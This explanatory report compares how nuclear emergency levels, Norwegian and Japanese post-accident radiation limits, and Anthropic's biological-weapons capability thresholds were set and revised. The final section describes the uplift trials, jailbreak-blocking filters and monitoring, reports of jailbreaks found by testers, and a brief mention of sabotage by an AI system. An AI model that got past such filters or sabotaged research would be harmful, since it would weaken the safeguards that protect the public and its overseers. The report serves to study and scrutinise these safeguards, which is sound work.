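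Monitors inside the containment can also cause false alarms by picking up radiation from nearby pipes and giving a high reading when nothing has leaked. A plant following the 2012 guide could have had to declare an emergency on that reading alone. NEI now requires a second sign of a leak, such as a falling water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. This makes a mistaken declaration less likely, but the crew must confirm two readings before it can count the barrier as lost.

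After the first round of exercises that simulated armed attacks, the NRC and the industry concluded that overlapping levels had caused confusion about whether to declare a General Emergency. They agreed in 2016 that plants could drop the level for attackers taking physical control of a site, because other levels already covered the consequences. NEI removed it from the 2024 guide.

NEI also expanded its advice on choosing instruments, partly in response to inspection findings on emergency preparedness. In a new section, it warned plants about past problems with the instruments used to project doses. It also told plants to check that staff have calibrated and maintained the instruments, because a well-chosen level can still fail if the instrument behind it is wrong.

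This record is better evidence that some levels were faulty than that crews were slow. NEI does not count how many emergencies plants declared, declared late or missed, so its summary cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The summary shows that a scheme can have precise numbers, federal approval and regular drills and still contain levels that a crew cannot use. In NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* (2026), dated June 10, NEI already asks about the new edition's level for a boiling water reactor that will not shut down.

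### Fewer emergencies at the bottom of the scale

In the 2024 edition, NEI also deleted seven initiating conditions for an Unusual Event, the lowest class, including a leak of reactor cooling water and a loss of control room indications, each lasting 15 minutes. It deleted the condition for an automatic shutdown that fails at first but succeeds on another attempt. It moved three conditions from Alert down to Unusual Event, including one for a reactor that does not shut down even after operators try from the main controls.

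NEI argues that these events pose too little risk to justify an emergency, and that plants have other procedures for handling them. If an event gets worse, it will meet a higher emergency action level. The dose thresholds for the higher emergency classes have not changed, but the 2012 threshold for an Unusual Event, a release above twice the plant's permitted rate for an hour, no longer exists.

The argument is reasonable for many of the deleted conditions, since a declaration that leads to nothing wastes attention. But plants must also promptly notify state and local governments of an Unusual Event, and the new edition removes some of those notices. Officials need the notice before anyone knows how the event will end, even if it looks minor afterwards because the plant handled it well. The people who drafted the change work for the industry that has to make the declarations, so the NRC's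 review is an important check. The NRC endorsed the edition in September 2025.

### Who may change a level

Each plant has its own scheme of emergency action levels, which endorsement does not change. Section 50.54(q) of the regulations controls how a plant may revise its scheme. The plant first assesses whether a proposed change would make its emergency plan less effective. If not, it may make the change without prior approval, but it must send the NRC a report with a summary of its analysis within 30 days after the change takes effect, and keep a record for three years. If the change would make the plan less effective, the plant must get approval first. Since a notice from the NRC (2009), plants have had to seek this approval by applying to amend their operating licences.

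Replacing the whole scheme always requires an application. The Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied on March 19, 2015, to adopt the 2012 edition of the guide. It sent three supplements over the next ten months, and the NRC approved the change in March 2016.

The NRC used to review more of the smaller changes to emergency action levels, and plants switching to industry guidance routinely asked for approval before acting. The NRC (2005) decided to review only significant changes in advance. This lets a plant correct a bad instrument reading quickly, but the plant makes the first judgement on whether its own change weakens the emergency plan, and the NRC may not see that judgement until the change is in force.

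In July 2026, the NRC proposed to narrow the test further. A plant would have to assess whether a change made its plan less effective only if the change affected the parts that matter most to public safety. Those parts include emergency classification, notification, dose assessment, protective measures, staffing and facilities. For other parts, the plant would check only that the changed plan still met the regulations. Because action levels are used to classify emergencies, changes to them would still be subject to the stricter test.

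The same proposal would end the requirement for regular reviews of the whole emergency programme by people who do not run it. The NRC calls these reviews redundant because it inspects the plants itself. The proposal would keep a yearly review of how each plant works with state and local authorities.

The proposal would also allow a smaller zone for the automatic protective measures that follow a General Emergency. The zone's radius, now about 10 miles for large reactors, could generally be anywhere from 2 to 10 miles. For reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power, the zone could end at the site boundary. The NRC says decades of accident studies have shown the 10-mile distance to be conservative, and that officials could still act farther out if conditions required it. An existing plant would need the agreement of state, local and tribal authorities before asking to change its zone. The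 1,000-millirem level would stay in the industry guide, but crossing it could trigger automatic protection for far fewer people.

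## Radiation limits changed after accidents: Norway 1986 and Fukushima 2011

Norway in 1986 and Japan in 2011 changed radiation limits during a crisis, whereas American plants usually revise their emergency action levels between accidents. Norway raised its limit for radioactive caesium in reindeer meat tenfold. Japan raised the dose limit for emergency workers to two and a half times its previous level, and applied a figure of 20 mSv a year to schoolchildren, whose ordinary limit was 1 mSv.

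### Norway's limit for reindeer meat

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, Norway had no nuclear emergency plan and no limits for radioactivity in food. Rain carried fallout onto the mountains and forests of central and southern Norway, where sheep and reindeer graze. In June the authorities set a limit of 600 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (Bq/kg) for most foods. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The authorities had begun to work out levels from what Norwegians eat, but according to Skuterud's *Living with an existing exposure situation due to accidental contamination*, they instead adopted figures that came from consultations among the Nordic countries and matched those of the European Community.

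By July, some reindeer contained 90,000 Bq/kg, 150 times the limit of 600 Bq/kg. The authorities banned reindeer meat from central and southern Norway that autumn and condemned 545 tons, according to Skuterud's *Lessons learned from post Chernobyl measures and stakeholder involvement in Norway*. Slaughtering began in November in the north, which produces about 70% of the country's reindeer meat, and the meat there generally exceeded the limit too. Norway would have had to throw away 85% of its production under the existing limit. On November 20 the Directorate of Health and the Ministry of Agriculture announced a new limit of 6,000 Bq/kg.

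*Regulatory and Practical Approach for Management of Reindeer in Norway* (Liland, 2016) gives two reasons for the change. Officials believed the old limit would end reindeer herding in Norway and, with it, the culture of the Sámi, the indigenous people who live by herding. They also knew the average Norwegian ate only about half a kilogram of reindeer meat a year. Before deciding, they visited Sámi in their district and consulted the herders' associations, the meat industry, and experts on radiation and health.

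Simple arithmetic supports the second reason. An average consumer who ate half a kilogram of meat at 6,000 Bq/kg in a year would take in 3,000 Bq. The Norwegian conversion is about 1 mSv per 80,000 Bq of caesium, so the dose would be about 0.04 mSv, roughly as much as from two single-view chest X-rays. A herder who ate a kilogram of the same meat every week would receive almost 4 mSv a year. The new limit, which was meant to save the herders' livelihood, therefore protected ordinary shoppers well but could not protect the herders themselves.

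Raising the limit also did little for the herders whom the fallout hit hardest. Reindeer in central and southern Norway averaged 50,000 to 60,000 Bq/kg that winter, many times the higher limit. Most of the meat that became legal came from the north. *The co-expertise experience in Norway after the Chornobyl accident* (Tomkiv, Oughton and Skuterud, 2026) recounts that the national herders' association supported the change, while many of the South Sámi were suspicious of it. Some thought the government wanted to pay less compensation for condemned animals. Others said that the more numerous North Sámi, who dominated the association, were protecting their own market. Herders also asked how meat that had been a health hazard at 600 Bq/kg could suddenly be safe, when Sweden's limit was 300.

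### What Norway added for the herders

Norway aimed to keep everyone's dose from food below 5 mSv in the first year and 1 mSv in each later year. For people who ate a lot of reindeer, the authorities converted those targets into intakes of 400,000 Bq in the first year and 80,000 Bq in each later year, and advised half as much for infants and for pregnant or nursing women. A leaflet in Norwegian and Sámi explained how much meat a person could eat at each level of contamination, and how to remove some of the caesium by salting meat or discarding the broth. Families whose own reindeer exceeded the old limit of 600 Bq/kg received money to buy other food.

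From 1987, inspectors measured live reindeer before slaughter. Herders could sell the cleaner animals and give the rest uncontaminated fodder for weeks while the caesium left their bodies. Herders had started trying this "clean feeding" before the government accepted it. Some families drove 300 to 500 kilometres south each autumn to gather clean lichen. Herders could also slaughter in autumn, when reindeer contained a quarter to a third as much caesium as in winter.

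The authorities also measured the caesium in the bodies of herders who volunteered. Each herder sat for 15 to 20 minutes in a chair with a radiation detector, and could see whether a change of diet had lowered their caesium level since the last visit. According to Skuterud, these measures together reduced herders' doses from food by 80 to 90% in the first year and by about 73% from 1986 to 2009. This is strong evidence that the higher limit did not leave the herders unprotected, although Skuterud worked for the radiation authority that ran much of the programme.

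The measures were hard on the herders. Meat from the north came without the blood, organs and hides that South Sámi families used for food and handicrafts, and some families disliked its taste. Payments for clean feeding often didn't cover its cost. Tomkiv and colleagues quote herders who called themselves "wards of the state" because they were raising animals that nobody could eat.

### How the Norwegian limit came down

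Contamination fell quickly at first because caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity every two years. Norway lowered the limit to 3,000 Bq/kg in 1994, after assessing what the extra clean feeding would cost. In 2002 the radiation authority considered 1,500 Bq/kg. It estimated that this would spare the population about 5 person-sieverts in total, which corresponds to a quarter of one cancer death on the linear model. The change would have cost more than twice the $100,000 per person-sievert that the authority was prepared to pay, so it left the limit at 3,000 Bq/kg. The NRC's current valuation works out at $520,000 per person-sievert, so an American regulator might have decided differently.

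Herders also opposed a lower limit by then. Some had thought the limit too lax in 1986, but herders had since come to rely on it to make a living. At meetings in 2008, their representatives said that a lower limit would force them to rebuild fences and start clean feeding again, and one compared it to "a new Chornobyl". Another asked what people would conclude from a stricter limit about the meat they had already eaten.

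Norway abolished its caesium limits for food on January 1, 2025. Komperød, Østmo and colleagues (2026), in *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat*, explain that fewer and fewer products exceeded the limits, and that a scientific committee had found in 2017 that the risk to the general population would stay low without any countermeasures. The government also considered the cost of enforcement, which by then fell mainly on sheep farmers. The advice to eat no more than 80,000 Bq a year still stands, but it no longer includes a halved limit for children and pregnant women, because research found them no more vulnerable to caesium than other people. The 3,000 Bq/kg figure also remains in use. Landbruksdirektoratet's *Forskrift om radioaktivitet i reinkjøtt* (2025), a circular from the Norwegian agriculture agency, sets it as the level above which herders can claim compensation.

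### Fukushima and the emergency worker limit

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within six weeks the government set or changed four thresholds, all of which it later revised.

| Threshold | First figure used in the accident | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to emergency workers | 250 mSv, up from 100 | 100 mSv from December 2011; 250 mSv for new emergencies from April 2016 |
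| Evacuation | Everyone within 3 km, extended to 20 km the next day | Also places where the dose could reach 20 mSv in a year |
| School playgrounds | 20 mSv a year | Aim of 1 mSv a year |
| Caesium in most food | 500 Bq/kg | 100 Bq/kg from April 2012 |

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare raised the worker limit effective March 14, three days after the earthquake. Members of the government's radiation council approved the change by e-mail, according to *Nuclear watchdog proposes raising maximum radiation dose to 250 millisieverts*, a 2015 Japanese news report. They feared that a limit of 100 mSv would leave the plant short of workers while its reactors were out of control.

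The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Overview of the outline of the draft Ministerial Ordinance for partial revision* gives the scientific grounds. The ICRP advised keeping emergency doses below about 500 mSv except to save lives, and the ministry knew of no clear evidence of acute illness below 250 mSv. Both grounds are sound, but the second covers only immediate illness. By the NRC's coefficient, a dose of 250 mSv adds 1.25 percentage points to a worker's risk of dying of cancer, compared with 0.5 at 100 mSv.

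In March alone, 138 plant workers received more than the old limit of 100 mSv, according to *Relationship between haematological data and radiation doses of TEPCO workers*, which uses figures from the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. Six workers exceeded the new limit, and two of them received more than 500 mSv. Most of the dose in those six cases came from radioactive material inside the body, which is harder to track during a shift than radiation from outside.

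The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare then lowered the limit in stages. From November 1 it allowed 250 mSv only for certain urgent jobs, such as restoring lost cooling in areas of high radiation. The limit for new workers on other tasks returned to 100 mSv, but those already at the plant kept the higher limit. The ministry said that most of the supervisors would otherwise have had to leave at once, which could have interrupted the work. It ended the exemption after nine months, when the government declared in December that the reactors were in a state of cold shutdown.

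The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, pointed out a less visible change made on April 28, when the ministry told regional labour offices to apply the annual limit less strictly to people who returned to ordinary nuclear work after the emergency. These workers could already have received a large emergency dose when they started a job whose limit was meant for people who had not.

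World Nuclear News' *Japan to raise worker emergency radiation exposure limits* (2015) reports that Japan's new nuclear regulator decided to raise the restored emergency limit of 100 mSv to 250 mSv from April 2016, this time before any accident. In Publication 146, which revised its advice on nuclear accidents in 2020, the ICRP similarly advises that the reference level for responders at the site should generally not exceed 100 mSv, but that a few hundred may be permissible in exceptional circumstances, to save lives or keep the accident from getting worse.

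### Evacuation by distance

Before the accident, official criteria tied evacuation to dose. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Effects of Radiation Exposure on Human Body*, from May 2011, lists the international criteria, under which people should shelter indoors at 5 to 50 mSv over two days and leave temporarily at 50 to 500 mSv over a week. The Japanese government used distance from the plant rather than dose. On the evening of March 11 it ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave, then extended the order to 10 kilometres the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening.

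Officials would have needed to forecast how much radioactive material would escape and where the wind would take it in order to use a dose criterion. The plant had lost power to most of its instruments, so nobody could make a reliable forecast. Drawing a circle on a map was a reasonable choice for the first day because the government could do it without a forecast and before any large release.

However, the circle matched the fallout poorly. Wind and rain left a band of heavy contamination to the northwest, well beyond 20 kilometres. On April 22 the government ordered people to leave places outside the circle, including the village of Iitate, where they might otherwise receive 20 mSv within a year. It gave them about a month. The dose criterion therefore took effect six weeks into the accident, when officials had measurements to use with it. By then the people of Iitate had been living in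 the fallout for more than a month.

The figure of 20 mSv came from the ICRP's reference levels. On March 21 the ICRP repeated its emergency range of 20 to 100 mSv for Japan and gave a lower range of 1 to 20 mSv a year for the period after the source is under control. So 20 mSv was the strictest level for an emergency and the most lenient for the recovery.

### Twenty millisieverts at school

The lenient side of that number caused the fiercest dispute. On April 19, 2011, the Ministry of Education said that schools in Fukushima could use their playgrounds normally if the reading there was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert. The ministry had worked backwards from 20 mSv a year by assuming that a child spends 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 hours inside a wooden building, where the dose rate is 40% of that outside:

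3.8 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv

This turned the annual dose into an action level that a teacher with a hand-held meter could apply. The formula was cautious in one respect, because fallout decays and a playground that started at 3.8 microsieverts per hour would drop below that level during the year. But it accepted a yearly dose for children that most nuclear workers never reach.

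Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert at the University of Tokyo, announced on April 29 that he would resign as an adviser to the prime minister's office. He objected to applying 20 mSv a year to schoolchildren and wanted the ordinary figure of 1 mSv. His protest mattered because he had spent his career in radiation protection and did not oppose nuclear power. On May 27, after weeks of protest by parents, the ministry said it would aim for 1 mSv a year at school and help pay to remove contaminated soil.

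Much of the anger arose because officials had not explained reference levels before the accident. The Ministry of the Environment's *ICRP Recommendations and Responses of the Japanese Government* says that they had been an unfamiliar concept in Japanese law. The public knew only the limit of 1 mSv a year and saw the government replace it with a number twenty times as high. Officials understood the first number as a limit and the second as a reference level, but they had to explain the difference for the first time to parents whose children were already using the playgrounds.

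The government's Nuclear Safety Commission later advised choosing a lower reference level from the range of 1 to 20 mSv a year, with 1 mSv as the long-term goal. *Scientific justifications for the political decision-making on environmental remediation* reports interviews with former officials who said that the governor and mayors of Fukushima went further and demanded an exhaustive clean-up, and that the national government agreed before the decontamination law came into force.

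### The food limit

The health ministry set provisional food limits on March 17, six days after the earthquake. It allowed 500 Bq/kg of caesium in grain, vegetables, meat and fish, aiming to keep the dose from caesium in food below 5 mSv a year. On April 1, 2012, it cut the limit to 100 Bq/kg for most foods and lowered the target dose to 1 mSv a year. *The Knowledge and Awareness for Radiocesium Food Monitoring*, a study of the Fukushima city of Nihonmatsu, reports that local governments had to test food at least weekly when levels came close to the provisional limits, and that Japan avoided widespread contamination of the food people ate.

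Health risk alone did not require a limit as low as 100 Bq/kg. By the Norwegian conversion, a person would have to eat 800 kilograms of food at that level to receive 1 mSv from caesium-137. In 2012 Norway was also aiming for 1 mSv a year, yet it allowed 3,000 Bq/kg in reindeer meat, thirty times the Japanese limit. The Norwegian limit covered a food that most people rarely eat, while the Japanese one had to cover a whole diet. Skuterud, contrasting the two countries, notes that governments also choose food limits to keep customers' trust and protect trade. The stricter limit may have helped Fukushima's farmers sell food that met it, but some food that had been legal in March could no longer be sold in April.

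### Doses received and deaths from evacuation

The doses to Fukushima residents were small. *Low-dose radiation from A-bombs elongated lifespan and reduced cancer mortality* reports estimates for 421,394 people over the first four months. The average dose from outside the body was 0.8 mSv, 99.4% of people received less than 3 mSv, and the highest dose was 25 mSv. The paper argues against the linear no-threshold model, but these estimates do not depend on that argument. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation.

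The response to the accident killed far more people than radiation did. *A message to Fukushima* puts the deaths associated with the accident at more than 1,600. These people did not die of radiation. Many were old or ill, and died after hurried evacuations from hospitals and care homes, or after months in temporary housing away from their families and usual doctors.

As a rough comparison, the linear model predicts about 17 lifetime cancer deaths from an average dose of 0.8 mSv among 421,394 people, or about 337 person-sieverts. It would predict 1,600 deaths only if the average dose were about 76 mSv, almost a hundred times the estimate. This comparison understates the benefit of evacuation, since doses were low partly because people had left. It also omits doses from food and from later months. Neither correction is likely to account for a difference that large, at least for the frailest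 evacuees. Many of them would probably have been safer sheltering until someone could move them with proper care.

*A message to Fukushima* blames the deaths on the government's use of 1 mSv as a limit for the public, arguing that it spread fear of radiation. This does not explain the first evacuation, which the government ordered based on distance from the plant while the reactors were still getting worse. Officials could not have known on March 12 that the doses would turn out so low. The argument is stronger for the months and years that followed, when a long-term goal of 1 mSv could make people reluctant to return to places where the added risk was small.

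### Adaptation or moving the line

Defenders of the changes can point out that, before the Fukushima accident, the ICRP advised using reference levels in place of the public dose limit after an accident. Japan's 250 mSv for workers and 20 mSv for the public were both within the ICRP's advice. Norway compared the dose to consumers with the damage to the herders, gave the herders separate protection, and lowered the limit when contamination fell. Some revisions also made the rules stricter, such as Japan's changes to its food limit and its target for schools.

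Critics say governments changed the limits to make inconvenient readings acceptable. *Dosed by Chernobyl and atomic tests, reindeer and their herders* (2018), published by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear International, cites Norway's 6,000 Bq/kg and Japan's 20 mSv as cases of "moving the radiation goalposts". It describes a herd at 2,100 Bq/kg that passed the Norwegian test but would have failed the original one. Even Skuterud, who defends the Norwegian policy, wrote that the authorities had shown herders that they could "manipulate" the limit.

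The critics are right about the order of events. Norwegian authorities raised the limit because the meat exceeded it, and Japanese officials raised the worker limit because they expected workers to reach it. But that does not make the new numbers wrong. The original limit of 600 Bq/kg was set without considering how little reindeer Norwegians ate, and enforcing it would have destroyed a livelihood to spare the average consumer a few hundredths of a millisievert. There is also a good case for 250 mSv, given what might have happened if the crew had left. The schoolyard figure is much harder to defend. Cleaning the playgrounds could have given children the same benefits at a lower dose, and the ministry offered to help with that only after the protests.

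The governments also gave people little reason to trust that the changes were temporary. Tomkiv and colleagues say Norway always intended to bring its limit back down, but Skuterud acknowledges that nobody said so explicitly in 1986. In Japan, ministries made the decisions within days, and parliament examined them only afterwards. Parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, the first independent commission in its history, partly to strengthen its oversight of nuclear power.

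Both countries have since set emergency limits in advance. Norway adopted a regulation in 2022 with food limits that match the European Union's and take effect only in a nuclear crisis. Japan held public consultations before it fixed the 250 mSv limit for future emergencies. *Re-establishment of post-accident procedures for setting emergency dose limits* (2019), which describes the Japanese process, notes that leading countries use widely different limits for emergency workers. It concludes that science alone cannot determine the limit and that a government also has to win public agreement to it, which is difficult to do within a few days during an accident.

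## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote its first threshold for biological weapons in September 2023, when it believed none of its models had reached that threshold. Norway and Japan, by contrast, wrote most of their emergency radiation limits during the emergency. Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times since. In May 2025 it applied the associated safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, without having decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

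### The wording up to May 2025

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered every kind of misuse and did not specify the attacker's skill, though Anthropic began its testing with biological weapons.

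The threshold that applied to Opus 4 was narrower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls it CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. Like OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, CBRN-3 concerns help for novices. Anthropic measures that help against its fixed 2023 baseline, assuming that such people have money, up to a year and full access to the model.

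In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help for experts. It covers models that could substantially improve the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. Under the working definition, such a model would enable a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to come close to matching a world-class state programme.

Neither threshold contains a number. In a footnote on CBRN-3, Anthropic says it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and instead keeps a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, but the public cannot check a model against it.

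Even the public wording is inconsistent. The summary in version 2.2 refers to people who create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them, while the detailed definition says "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Under the detailed definition, a model that helped with only one of those steps could cross the threshold. This matters for Opus 4 because testers found it useful at some stages but poor at others.

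### How Anthropic judges a crossing

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests that a model would fail before it became dangerous, much like an alert threshold. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give warning about a sixfold increase ahead of the danger. If a model failed a test and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

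Anthropic gave up the fixed margin after a year. In October 2024, it reported that its latest tests had run three days late. It also reported that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

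Under the new approach in version 2.2, Anthropic must make a case that a model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". To make the case, staff must work out how attackers might use the model and test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. They must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get useful answers, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

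Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. One internal team writes a report on the model and another criticises the report, and then the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, but they do not need a regulator's approval. The rule favours caution when the evidence is unclear, but the people who judge whether it is unclear run the company that wants to release the model.

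### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested Opus 4 alongside a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the most direct test, a trial comparing people with and without AI help. Groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

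The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divides the assisted score by the control score and calls the result "uplift". It was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

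That caution was justified, because the trial was too small to give a precise answer. The Opus 4 and control scores each had a margin of 13 percentage points. The uplift would be 1.3 if the control score were at the top of its range and the Opus 4 score at the bottom, and 6.3 if the positions were reversed. Those are extreme cases, but the range between them includes both of Anthropic's cut-offs. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's 25%, which is below the upper cut-off. The trial could therefore leave a model's safety unproven, but had no way to show that the model was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard.

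It could also overstate the risk of a real attack, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, which requires materials and practical laboratory skill. But it could understate the risk because the participants had two days, while CBRN-3 assumes an attacker with up to a year.

For the expert red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They wrote a report on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, rather than applying a numerical pass mark. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

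Anthropic also gave the models several tests without human participants:

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long planning task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long planning task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 specialist questions | Matches or beats experts on about 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |
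| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

The results conflict. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one long task but did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the specialist questions, which Anthropic considers unreliable because people graded the answers. The image questions could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, because Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had already outscored the experts.

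Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4 but could for Sonnet 4. The evidence on Sonnet 4 was weaker than this conclusion suggests. On both long tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation, and the trial had used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. However, the red-teamers found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4.

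The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published evidence was mostly about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on the British and American AI safety institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed the nuclear and radiological risks, but shared only general results with Anthropic, which does not publish them.

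To rule out the higher threshold, CBRN-4, Anthropic had one specialist question the models over two days. It also gave the models six computational tasks, and they scored clearly below the level of concern on four. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from being able to help experts as much as CBRN-4 describes.

### The safeguards that followed

Anthropic did not base its decision to apply the safeguards on test results alone. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the model proved to need the safeguards. It wanted them ready before they were required and expected to learn from running them. It also reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model did not need ASL-3 protections.

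The measures against misuse mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic added AI filters that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the danger comes from help over many conversations, so the filters are not designed to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact. Slower monitoring systems check for anything the filters missed, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which Anthropic aims to fix within days or weeks.

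In one set of tests, the filters blocked every harmful answer that Opus 4 gave to biology questions. But Anthropic also reported that outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it had identified fixes.

Filters can also block legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about a later model, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that blocked all discussion of toxins would hinder such work. Anthropic therefore lets some organisations use Claude with fewer restrictions after checking their legitimacy and security.

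The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without the filters. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them out at that speed would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

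If Anthropic's safeguards had not been ready, version 2.2 would have required it to use temporary safeguards that gave the same assurance or, failing that, to withdraw the model. Anthropic would also have had to pause training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were ready, so the release of Opus 4 did not test whether the company would accept a halt.

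### The security change eight days earlier

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Its one substantive change made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

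Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that CBRN-3 is about many people gaining access to an unprotected model, which is more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so protecting against them would do little to reduce the risk. For its separate threshold on AI research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI system, which does not depend on theft.

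Critics questioned whether the change was small, since Anthropic had not said how many employees had that kind of access. They also pointed out that criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to protect the weights against organised crime and corporate spies, but critics doubted that it could do so without guarding against misuse of employees' access. A thief might also steal the model for its commercial value, and copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons.

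Anthropic's argument is reasonable for the novices in CBRN-3, who are far more likely to try a jailbreak than to recruit an employee. It is weaker for the standard as a whole, which also has to protect later, more capable models until they reach the next threshold.

The timing of the change is also a problem. Some critics suspected that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard when the company found it could not rule out CBRN-3, though they acknowledged that temporary measures could have kept it in compliance. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and its policy required board approval. But outsiders could not tell whether the company changed the standard because the old one was wrong or because it could not meet the old one in time.

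Another dispute concerned the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped the promise in March 2025, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. Version 2.2 does define the capability threshold, CBRN-4, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it, but the company left the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". The objection is therefore right about the safeguards, but not if it means that Anthropic had nothing to test against.

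### "Non-novel" and "novel" weapons

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, separating what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. The threshold for novices became "non-novel" weapons production, or CB-1. It still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for expert teams became "novel" weapons production, or CB-2.

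Anthropic soon changed the novel weapons threshold again. The table compares the 2025 wording with the wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | CBRN-4, May 2025 | Novel weapons, April 2026 | Novel weapons, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | State programmes with moderate resources | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
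| What the model can do | Substantially improve weapons development | Significantly help to make and use weapons | Replace one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | Not specified | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's planned response | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet specified | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Same as April |

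The July wording dates from version 3.3, which took effect on May 26. Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the threshold now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help.

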